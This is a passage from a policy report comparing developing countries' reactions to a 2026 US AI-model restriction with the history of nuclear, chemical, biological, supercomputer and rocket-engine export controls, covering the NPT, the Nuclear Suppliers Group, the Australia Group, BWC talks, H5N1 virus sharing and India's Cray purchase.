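The Group of 77's joint texts became milder after the June order. They might have become angrier if the order had convinced developing countries that AI safety was a cover for denying them AI. On 8 April the group asked the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss how unilateral coercive measures affect developing countries' ability to benefit from AI. It wanted the subject included in a session on society, culture and the economy, alongside AI's effect on jobs. In May it said that measures restricting technology flows needed careful examination. When it spoke at the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, it mentioned neither such measures nor the order.

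The G77 made its complaint two months before the order, so the order can't have caused it. The complaint didn't originate with the diffusion rule either, because the group had already asked for an end to "discriminatory restrictions" on advanced technologies in May 2023. That request came after the first broad American chip controls on China, in October 2022, but didn't name them. The group objected to unilateral measures before the United States restricted any particular AI model, and would probably continue to object without such a restriction.

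The members may still have been unhappy in July, even though their statement was milder than the one in April. The order was already gone by the time they met in Geneva, and the group was opening a new forum. In April it had been bargaining over an agenda, where it makes sense to list every grievance.

BRICS had more time, but its wording on AI hardly changed between May and September, and the unilateral measures it reportedly criticised in September were trade barriers. Some members had their own reasons not to press the matter. India had its assurance from Washington, and the Emirates had better access to American chips than before. Members with neither advantage may have been angrier than the joint text suggests.

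The comparison rules out the strongest version of the prediction, that one abrupt safety order would turn the joint positions of the G77 or BRICS against AI restrictions. It can't rule out a slower loss of trust, which would appear first in what individual governments buy, build and refuse to sign. India's reported review of its AI strategy is an early sign of this. The government responded to the order by planning to depend less on American models, but continued talks with Washington about access to them.

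## What nuclear controls show about charges of denial

American controls on AI are too recent to show whether resentment of them will do lasting damage. Nuclear controls have existed for more than fifty years, and developing countries have accused exporters of denying them technology for most of that time. Nearly all of those countries still joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and stayed in it, but their resentment made it harder to agree on stricter rules later.

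### The treaty bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) because they tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire one and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody has diverted nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons.

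The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, contains two main promises in return. Article IV affirms members' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", as long as they keep their promise about weapons. Members also agree to exchange equipment, materials and information, with regard for the needs of developing areas. In Article VI, all members, with or without nuclear weapons, promise to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

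Members have argued ever since about how much Article IV obliges exporters to sell. The hardest cases are enrichment and reprocessing. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it further for a bomb, and reprocessing separates plutonium, another bomb material, from used fuel. Miller (2017) notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that the right to peaceful technology can include both processes. A government refused an enrichment plant can therefore complain of a broken promise, and the exporter can reply that it never promised to sell one.

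Historians doubt that the treaty began as a fair exchange. According to H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), a forum for scholars of international history, newer research shows that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against proliferation for less noble reasons than those given in the usual account. But most members came to treat the treaty as a bargain, and they judged later export rules by that bargain.

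### India's test and the suppliers' response

India refused to join the NPT because it objected to a permanent division between states that were allowed to have nuclear weapons and states that weren't. In May 1974 it tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water.

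Exporters concluded that a buyer's promise was not enough. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and published common rules in 1978. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 members. Members decide by consensus and enforce the rules through their own export laws. Most countries that buy nuclear technology had no part in writing the rules, although Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa are now members.

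The United States also acted on its own. Miller writes that in the 1970s it opposed planned sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In every case it at least partly succeeded in stopping the sale or tightening the safeguards. A 1978 law then required buyers of American nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those the United States had not supplied. The NSG adopted a similar rule in 1992.

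The 1978 law affected existing customers too. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station, and India had accepted safeguards there. India wouldn't accept them at all its nuclear sites, so the United States stopped supplying fuel, and France took over in 1982. India had kept its promises about Tarapur and still lost its supplier, much as users of Fable 5 lost a model in 2026 because of someone else's jailbreak.

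Later restrictions also affected NPT members in good standing. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the United States has tried to keep enrichment and reprocessing technology even from its closest partners. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked suppliers to ban sales of the technology to any state that didn't already have it, but they couldn't agree. The ban would have created a second permanent division, between states that could make nuclear fuel and states that had to buy it. The Obama administration instead tried to attach conditions to individual cooperation agreements.

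### Objections from the non-aligned states

The Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 mostly developing members and overlaps heavily with the G77, has stated its objections in its summit documents. In Havana in 2006, its leaders noted with concern that "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" of material, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes persisted. Earlier summits had used the same words. The leaders wanted controls that all states could help negotiate and that didn't block what developing countries needed to develop.

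Developing countries had also pursued the complaint at the UN. A 1977 General Assembly resolution supported wider cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy and led to a 1987 conference in Geneva, but governments there couldn't agree on any principles. The G77's arguments in its requests on AI are very similar to those it made about nuclear technology decades earlier.

The non-aligned states supported some controls. When the treaty's members extended it indefinitely in 1995, they also agreed that new buyers of nuclear material should have to accept safeguards on all their facilities and make a binding promise not to acquire weapons. Developing countries thereby endorsed a rule that suppliers had adopted among themselves only three years earlier. Non-aligned members have since asked for a ban on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty, which would be stricter than the suppliers' current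 practice. They objected mainly to having no say in the rules and to restrictions on states that had kept their promises.

Iran has made the accusation of technology denial more sharply than most. The newspaper Iran Daily complains that states without nuclear weapons face suspicion when they pursue peaceful technology that Article IV allows them. But Iran's record gives other governments grounds for suspicion. Between 1988 and 1992 it carried out secret reprocessing experiments, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article, using material from a Tehran research reactor that the United States had supplied for civilian use before the 1979 revolution. Iran is therefore a poor example of an innocent buyer, but its complaint about how exporters treat other members could still be valid.

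### The 2008 exception for India

In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) exempted India from its rule that buyers must place all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. India agreed to put its civilian reactors under safeguards and repeated that it would not test again. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it could now buy reactors and fuel on terms that suppliers had supposedly reserved for countries that renounced nuclear weapons.

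Supporters of the exception had serious arguments. India had not sold weapons technology, and its reactors were running at about half capacity for lack of uranium, so the controls were depriving people of electricity. But Washington also wanted a closer partner in Asia. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, Matthew Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance* includes American cooperation with India from 2001 to 2008 among its cases of nuclear aid as a tool of foreign policy.

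Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to resist India's exemption. China later supplied more reactors to Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the treaty. China said an older agreement covered the reactors, although other suppliers doubted this. Pakistan wanted an exemption like India's and didn't get one.

No member left the NPT because of India's exemption, but the exemption made the suppliers' rules look negotiable for a country with a large market and good relations with Washington. India's experience also helps explain its approach to AI. It had been subject to nuclear controls for decades, and to others on rocket engines and supercomputers, before it negotiated a special arrangement on nuclear trade. After the Fable 5 order in 2026, it again asked Washington for assurances of its own, whereas the G77 asks for rules that apply to everyone.

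### Brazil, Argentina and the Additional Protocol

In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States pressed both governments to drop enrichment and reprocessing from the deal. Brazil's military then ran a secret nuclear programme alongside the civilian one, and in 1987 the government announced that Brazil could enrich uranium by itself. The data Miller uses list Brazil among the states that pursued a bomb. Brazil's experience is some evidence that denial can push a state towards developing the technology itself, although the military government also had its own ambitions and a rival in Argentina.

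Civilian governments in Argentina and Brazil ended the rivalry. In 1991 they created a joint inspection body, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants, alongside the IAEA. Brazil had long called the NPT discriminatory and did not join it until 1998, but it accepted inspections in 1991, when Argentina accepted the same ones.

Brazil still refuses the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets the IAEA demand more information and visit more places. The IAEA drew it up in the 1990s after its inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret weapons programme, and most NPT members have since accepted it. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil's government refused to take on further restrictions until nuclear-armed states made progress on disarmament. Brazil probably has reasons other than resentment, since it also wants to protect the design of its enrichment machines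 and its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine.

The NSG reached a compromise in 2011. It made the Additional Protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, but for the time being accepted a regional inspection arrangement, in practice ABACC, as a substitute. This avoided a confrontation with two countries that had given up any interest in a bomb, but the IAEA still has less access in Brazil than in Germany or Japan.

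### Whether resentment weakened nonproliferation

Supplier controls caused resentment, but there is much less evidence that this resentment led more states to seek nuclear weapons. Fewer than 100 states belonged to the NPT when suppliers first met in 1975, compared with 187 by 2000 and about 190 now. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all joined in the 1990s, as suppliers were tightening their rules.

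Membership is an imperfect measure, because Iraq and Libya both sought nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT. A Stanton Foundation workshop paper notes that the treaty is irrelevant or marginal in most scholarly explanations of why states renounce the bomb, which emphasise threats, alliances, technology and domestic politics instead. If those explanations are right, resentment of the treaty did little harm partly because the treaty wasn't what held most states back.

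The number of new weapons programmes is a better measure. According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen countries started one between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. Whatever its cause, the decline happened as controls got stricter and complaints about them continued.

Damage to the treaty could still build up slowly. Kaplow (2014) used data on violations of nuclear nonproliferation rules and found that states' compliance depends on the institution's track record. States comply partly because they expect others to, so each visible violation gives the rest less reason to comply. By this reasoning, exceptions for favoured countries could also damage the treaty if other members see them as broken promises.

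The treaty's last three review conferences, which are held roughly every five years, ended without an agreed document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The latest ended in New York on 22 May 2026, and its president, Vietnam's Do Hung Viet, called the result "disastrous". The United States had insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

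Export controls were not the main cause of any of the three failures. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that each conference deadlocked over a single regional issue. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station, and the United States did so in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The Arms Control Association reports that members still expressed general support for the treaty in 2026, including for its promise of peaceful technology. But *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes peaceful uses as one of the areas still in dispute.

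Resentment has probably had the most effect on attempts to strengthen the rules. The clearest example is Brazil, which has refused the Additional Protocol while staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keeping its promise not to build weapons.

### Whether sharing technology buys restraint

The treaty is based on the assumption that states will give up weapons more readily if they get civilian technology in return. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that civilian nuclear help can have the opposite effect. He analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. He found a link even for help that people usually think harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research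 reactors. Short studies of India and Pakistan supported the statistics.

In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann's article. Kroenig's research had linked the bomb to a narrower category of help, namely enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. It is also hard to tell from such data whether the civilian agreements or the desire for a bomb came first. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign civilian agreements, so the agreements may partly result from its intentions.

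Miller also points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power station, so he counted power reactors instead of agreements. For each country and each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether the country had a reactor and whether it began pursuing nuclear weapons the following year.

| What counts as a nuclear energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme without one | Yearly chance with one |
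|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |

The second comparison seems to support Fuhrmann, but it rests on very few cases. The rates imply about fifteen new weapons programmes in the whole period, four of them in countries with a reactor operating or under construction. Countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrialised, which makes it easier to attempt a bomb. Once Miller allowed for this, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. A country's industrial capacity was a much stronger predictor. He also found that, among countries that tried to get a bomb, those with an energy programme were only slightly more likely to succeed. They succeeded in four of nine attempts, compared with three of eight for the others.

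Miller accepts that his tests might miss a real effect because nuclear programmes are so rare. He thinks the link is weak because civilian programmes make a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. They draw the attention of inspectors and spies and depend on foreign fuel and equipment that suppliers can cut off.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied help from the IAEA, which earlier research had left out. The agency gives members technical assistance with work such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and nuclear power. Brown and Kaplow compared records of this aid with states' pursuit of weapons and found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers making and handling reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. Again, some of these states may have asked for the help because they wanted a bomb, but the aid did not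 reliably produce restraint, even though it came from the agency that inspects for the treaty.

Hymans (2011) argues from the history of Yugoslavia under Tito that international civilian nuclear cooperation can even hamper a developing country's ability to build a bomb, because foreign training and contacts can make it easier for scientists to leave a badly run weapons programme. One country is weak evidence for a general rule, but the case is a reason not to assume that every trained scientist brings a country closer to a weapon.

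These studies give little support to the idea that supplying nuclear technology is enough to secure restraint on weapons. They give more support to sharing ordinary uses widely while restricting the few technologies that make bomb material. A former American official argues in New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* that a country turned away by the United States may buy from a competitor with weaker safeguards. Likewise, a Kenyan ministry refused by an American AI company might turn to a Chinese model.

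### Sanctions and dependence

The threat of losing trade or protection seems to have restrained some states more reliably than gifts of technology have. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) combines statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 with a new dataset of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Miller found that since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to stop weapons programmes already running but have deterred other states from starting them.

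Looking only at sanctioned states makes sanctions seem less effective than they are. A government that depends on American trade and protection has a lot to lose, so it never starts a programme and is never sanctioned. The states that are sanctioned are mostly isolated and care less about American pressure. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, adds that a threat can also stop an existing programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up programmes they had begun.

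These findings should worry developing countries that complain about dependence, because the pressure worked best on the most dependent states. They also show that a policy can work even when it denies countries technology and they resent it. But South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their defence, and losing access to an AI model would threaten a government much less than losing that protection.

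Pressure also needs a credible reward for complying. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, argued that Washington had punished Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even after they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes. It warned that sanctions would become less useful if this continued. A reviewer of Miller's work for ISSF cited President Trump's reversal of the Iran nuclear deal as a sign of how tempting it is for presidents to abandon their predecessors' commitments. A government that was offered AI access in exchange for accepting limits would have the same reason to doubt that the offer would outlast an American election.

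### Where the comparison with model weights fails

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are scarce and difficult to make, so a stolen bomb design isn't enough to build a bomb. By contrast, anyone who downloads a model's weights can use the model as soon as they find chips to run it on. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to these materials, but companies use millions of them for ordinary work.

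Reactors and reprocessing plants are large and fixed in place, so inspectors can visit them and measure what goes in and out. Even so, Iraq and North Korea hid important parts of their programmes for years. Copies of a model are far harder to find, because a file can sit on any of millions of computers and copying it leaves no physical trace. Inspectors could more easily monitor the large data centres where companies train frontier models, so proposals for an AI body modelled on the IAEA are more plausible for training than for published weights.

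Nuclear suppliers keep their influence after a sale because reactors need fuel. In 2017, by Miller's count, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). An AI company has similar influence over users who reach its model through its servers, but not over those who download a published model, because they need nothing more from the company.

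The NPT is also an agreement among governments, which own or closely supervise nearly all nuclear facilities. Private companies develop most frontier AI models, and the fear is that criminals and small groups, as well as states, will misuse them. Kenya's government can promise never to use AI for a cyberattack, but that wouldn't stop a gang in Nairobi from using a downloaded model for one. The government would have to police its own citizens, and its inspectors would have far less to examine than they would at a nuclear power station.

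The largest difference between reactors and open weights is that published weights can be easily copied. An exporter can sell a reactor to Japan, refuse one to Libya and ask Brazil for extra inspections. A developer that publishes weights, or withholds them from everyone, can't choose among countries in this way. The nuclear disputes over favoured buyers, such as India in 2008, are therefore more relevant to chips and hosted models, where suppliers can choose their customers.

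Being refused AI models also affects a country differently from being refused nuclear technology. A country that can't buy an enrichment plant can still buy reactor fuel and get the same electricity, provided its suppliers are reliable. Paying to use a model on a company's servers is a less complete substitute for having its weights. Because AI has many more uses than enriched uranium, a broad restriction could affect far more of a country's economy than the NSG's rules did.

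## What biological, chemical, missile and computing controls show

Controls on chemicals, microbes, rocket engines and computers are more comparable to AI controls than nuclear controls are, because they cover knowledge and goods with mostly ordinary uses. Chemists can turn an ingredient of ballpoint-pen ink into mustard gas, and a fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. A government that restricts such goods will inconvenience many more honest buyers than weapon makers.

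### Promises of peaceful exchange

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, bans germ weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans chemical ones. Nearly every country belongs to both. As with the nuclear treaty, members that gave up the weapons got promises about peaceful technology in return.

In Article X of the BWC, members promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology, and to apply the treaty without hampering other members' economic or technological development. Article XI of the CWC contains similar promises and a stronger one, that members will not keep restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their treaty obligations and impede peaceful trade in chemicals or the spread of chemical knowledge.

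The word "incompatible" leaves room for export controls. Both treaties also forbid members to help anyone make the weapons, and exporters say they can't keep that promise without checking who is buying. If Germany refused to license the export of a fermenter to a laboratory in Tehran, it could cite the ban on assistance, and Iran could cite Article X. Nobody has the authority to settle the dispute. *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that without a supporting institution, each member decides for itself what the article covers and whether it has complied.

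Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit chemical plants to check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country that passes has some evidence that it buys chemicals for peaceful purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so a country that others suspect of having a secret biological weapons programme can't easily prove them wrong.

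### The Australia Group

In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment from Western companies through ordinary trade. Fifteen governments met in Brussels in 1985, at Australia's suggestion, to coordinate their export controls. The Australia Group, as it is now called, consists of 42 countries and the European Union. It lists chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment, along with related software and know-how, and members require a licence to export anything on the lists. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, which agree to consult it before approving essentially the same sale.

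The rules have no legal force of their own, and listing an item doesn't ban its sale, but developing countries have long objected that a self-selected club treats treaty members as suspects. They also resent that the group kept its controls after the CWC took effect in 1997. In August 1992, as the treaty negotiations were ending, Australia had told the other negotiators that the group's members would review their controls, with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied with the treaty.

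Members of the group can reply that joining a treaty doesn't prove compliance. Syria joined the CWC in 2013, and international investigators later found that it had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. But if a supplier makes an offer to secure agreement on a treaty, then decides that the offer's conditions were never met, its next offer will be less credible.

Iran has been among the group's most persistent critics, even though it suffered more than any other country from the lax exports that led to the group's creation. Being a victim of proliferation therefore does not necessarily make a government favour supplier controls.

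It is hard to measure how much the controls have prevented. They made Iraq's purchases slower and more expensive, and Iraq responded by using middlemen and trying to make more of the ingredients itself. They did not hinder Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that killed more than a dozen people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, because it bought its chemicals inside Japan.

There is also little sign that the controls held back whole industries. India and China built two of the world's largest chemical and pharmaceutical industries while outside the Australia Group. India had criticised such groups for decades but joined in 2018, which suggests that it objected partly to being excluded, and less to controls themselves. Argentina and Mexico are also members.

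Resentment also didn't keep countries out of the treaties. The CWC has 193 members, partly because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Resentment has done more damage to negotiations to strengthen the BWC.

### The Article X talks up to 2026

Members of the BWC spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol on inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. They did not agree on a serious new attempt until their 2022 review conference. There they decided to develop a mechanism, open to all members, to support cooperation and assistance under Article X (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). They also planned a second mechanism to review new science that might make biological weapons easier to build.

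Negotiators have closely linked the cooperation and science mechanisms. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from the August talks in Geneva, describes delegates reordering paragraphs so that the decisions on the two would mirror each other. As a result, a dispute over export licences can delay advice on dangerous biology.

Transfers are the hardest subject. Importing countries want the right to challenge a refused export licence, while exporting countries want the final say on what might contribute to a weapon. Delegates discuss this together with unilateral coercive measures, which the G77 has also raised in talks on AI. CBW Events reports that views on both have differed strongly for decades. In August, a small group led by India and Norway secured agreement on one paragraph about restrictions by recalling what earlier conferences had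 said, but part of the passage remained in dispute.

Money is another difficulty. India recalled that all members were originally going to have to pay into the fund for cooperation, but that negotiators made contributions voluntary to win consensus. The Netherlands wanted the fund to accept money from donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union, but the United States objected. Delegates also disagreed about whether donors should sit on the small group that would oversee the work.

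The talks don't divide neatly between rich and poor countries. Brazil chairs them. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while most others broadly supported the draft. Only the United States opposed a wider pool of donors. Some small delegations had only one person available most of the time, so they couldn't follow the parallel meetings. The G77 raised the same problem about the AI Dialogue.

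Progress was modest at the February session, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). By the end of August, negotiators had agreed 93.5% of the text formally or informally, but they can withdraw that agreement if they reject the text as a whole. As of 5 December 2026, they had not adopted the report. The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

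Individual delegates have begun to ask whether another forum might work better. CBW Events suggests that an obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of Article X. Developing countries have used the consensus rule to keep cooperation on the agenda for decades, but if they withhold consensus for too long, others may move the security work to a forum where developing countries have no promise of cooperation to invoke.

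### Indonesia and the H5N1 samples

In the dispute over bird flu, it was a developing country that withheld virus samples. For decades, countries had freely sent influenza viruses to a network of laboratories run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing and supplied strains to vaccine makers. In late 2006, Indonesia, where H5N1 bird flu had killed dozens of people, stopped sending its samples.

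Indonesia reportedly acted because an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given the WHO (Fidler, 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*). The WHO then acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia complained that poor countries gave away virus samples and then couldn't afford the vaccines made from them. The American Society of International Law quotes a blunter Indonesian version of this complaint: "when the pandemic occurs, they survive and we die".

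Indonesia's lawyers relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which lets countries set conditions on access to their genetic resources. Fidler thinks the treaty suited the case poorly, because governments wrote it to protect plants and other resources that people had conserved and cultivated, whereas everyone wanted to eradicate H5N1. But he finds Indonesia's basic claim plausible, since no treaty in force at the time obliged it to share the samples.

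International health regulations that took effect in June 2007 require countries to share "public health information" about possible emergencies. Lawyers disagreed about whether that includes virus samples. The United States said it did, and that withholding samples would break the rules. Indonesia could point out that the regulations never mention sharing samples.

Indonesian officials describe their position in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* and say most developing countries supported it. Critics thought the tactic reckless. A commentary in Project Syndicate, *When "Sovereignty" Risks Global Health*, complained that since 2005 Indonesia had shared samples from only two of more than 135 people known to have caught the virus. Indonesia was withholding information that could have warned its neighbours and its own people of a more contagious strain.

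In March 2007 the United States and Japan promised $18 million to help six countries, including Indonesia, make and store vaccines, but this didn't end the dispute. Two months later the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, asked WHO to create a vaccine stockpile and draft fair terms for sharing viruses and benefits. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September 2007, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, but the underlying disagreement continued. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* describes the same worries about access returning in 2009, when a different influenza virus caused a pandemic and negotiators still had no agreement.

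### Samples in exchange for vaccines

WHO members unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. It applies only to influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. According to the WHO progress report *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, countries share the viruses, and manufacturers that use the WHO's laboratory network make an annual cash contribution. Companies that receive the viruses also sign contracts that commit them in advance to certain contributions. For example, a vaccine maker might promise to donate a tenth of its production in a pandemic, or to reserve that share for the WHO at an affordable price.

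Over fifteen years the framework has collected $350 million, supported 86 countries and produced more than 100 contracts, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. The contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. Split equally among those countries, the money would come to about $4 million each, enough to improve a laboratory but not to build a vaccine industry.

The promised vaccines matter more, but that promise is untested because no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011. During the Covid-19 pandemic, which the framework didn't cover, India and the European Union both restricted vaccine exports. A government could likewise restrict exports of doses that a company had promised to the WHO. Still, Indonesia got much of what it had asked for, and the world's supply of samples became more reliable than it had been in 2007.

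Negotiators have since tried to extend the exchange to other diseases. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the rules on sharing pathogens to an annex. Countries can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional body for the Americas. On 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave negotiators another year. They hadn't finished by 13 November, when they recommitted to a May 2027 deadline, as reported in WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

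The main dispute is about when obligations should begin. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *WHA79* that developing countries want companies and researchers to sign binding contracts when they get access to a pathogen or its genetic sequence. More than 80 countries submitted draft contracts along those lines in December 2025. Buder (2026) explains in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that the European Union and other industrialised countries fear that uniform obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow science and drive users to get pathogens elsewhere.

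African countries have proposed a network in which the country supplying a pathogen keeps control of the material and raw data. The European Union's version would connect existing laboratories and databases, with different kinds of access for different users. Buder notes that both proposals include binding contracts and a way to trace where a sample came from, so the two sides are closer than they were in 2007.

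In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, James Love (2026), who campaigns for wider access to medicines, argues that the basic bargain is weak because a country rarely has the only copy of a virus. Laboratories share samples, and other countries have outbreaks of the same disease. Proving which company used which sequence may also be impractical. He would impose the obligations when a company seeks permission to sell a vaccine, because a government can refuse that permission regardless of how the company got the virus.

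His objection is even stronger for model weights, so benefit sharing for AI will probably have to rely on something a supplier still controls, such as compute or hosted access.

### The Cray computers and PARAM

India's attempt to buy a US supercomputer in the 1980s is the case closest to today's chip controls. India wanted the machine to forecast the monsoon, on which its farmers depend. American officials worried that India would use it to design nuclear weapons or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. The two countries took a year to reach even a tentative agreement on safeguards, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

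India had asked for the Cray XMP-24, which has two processors. In October 1987 the United States refused but approved the single-processor XMP-14, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. No country outside the West had been allowed to buy the XMP-14 before, though an oil company in Saudi Arabia had one. The next month a minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the smaller machine met India's needs and used identical processors. He had good reason to play down the refusal, but the restriction was partial, not complete as popular accounts often claim.

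The XMP-14 entered service at India's weather-forecasting centre, NCMRWF, in March 1989. The American conditions were strict, and *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the machine was under direct American security until 1994. The conditions also seem to have worked, since the Indian press complained in 1992 that staff had turned away scientists who wanted to use the computer for work on combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray cited those complaints as proof that its safeguards were effective, but they also show that American worries about military use were realistic.

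Cray built another machine, priced at $10 million, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Critics of the sale argued in The Washington Post (1990) that supplying supercomputers to Brazil, India and Israel would help countries with secret nuclear and missile programmes. American officials argued about the conditions for two years. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reports that India gave up waiting in December 1992, when hardly anyone wanted the ageing machine any more.

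India had meanwhile built its own supercomputer. In 1988, after the 1987 refusal but well before the Bangalore sale collapsed, the government set up a research centre, C-DAC, to develop one. C-DAC produced the first PARAM machine in 1991. PARAM connected as many as 256 small, readily available computers to work together on a problem. According to Auerbach, Indian scientists developed it in three years for $10 million, the price of the Cray, and sold it for about $350,000. Its 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian institutes.

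Auerbach reports that the latest PARAM was 28 times more powerful than the Cray India had agreed to buy. He doesn't explain the measure, and such comparisons often use a machine's theoretical top speed. Programmers have to divide a problem among all the processors to get near that speed, which is easy for some problems and very hard for others. The Cray was also an old design, and PARAM was far less powerful than the best American machines.

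The two sides drew opposite lessons from PARAM. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the sale, thought India's need to build its own computer vindicated the policy. He said that someone's ability to make a pistol "doesn't mean you sell him an AK-47". A Cray executive said the US government had "essentially created competition" for American computer makers.

Milhollin was right that making a rival work harder can slow it down. But the United States also gave up the oversight its staff could have over the XMP-14, a Cray in Delhi. India could use PARAM for nuclear research, or sell it to Iran, without asking anyone. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, though this alone doesn't show whether a faster computer had helped.

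PARAM didn't end India's reliance on American technology either. Later models used processors from Sun Microsystems and then IBM, according to Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer*. The US government had relaxed its controls by 1996, when an American company shipped a supercomputer to the Indian Institute of Science, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998). In 2018 India's two fastest supercomputers were both Crays used for weather and climate research, according to Feldman (2018), in *India installs multi-petaflop supercomputers at two weather and climate centers*. India had given the same purpose when it was refused a Cray three decades earlier.

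### Russian rocket engines

The refusal of rocket engines delayed India much longer. A cryogenic engine burns extremely cold liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. It gets more push from each kilogram of fuel than other engines do, so it can help lift heavy communications satellites into high orbits. In January 1991 India's space agency, ISRO, agreed to buy such engines and the knowledge to make them from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos.

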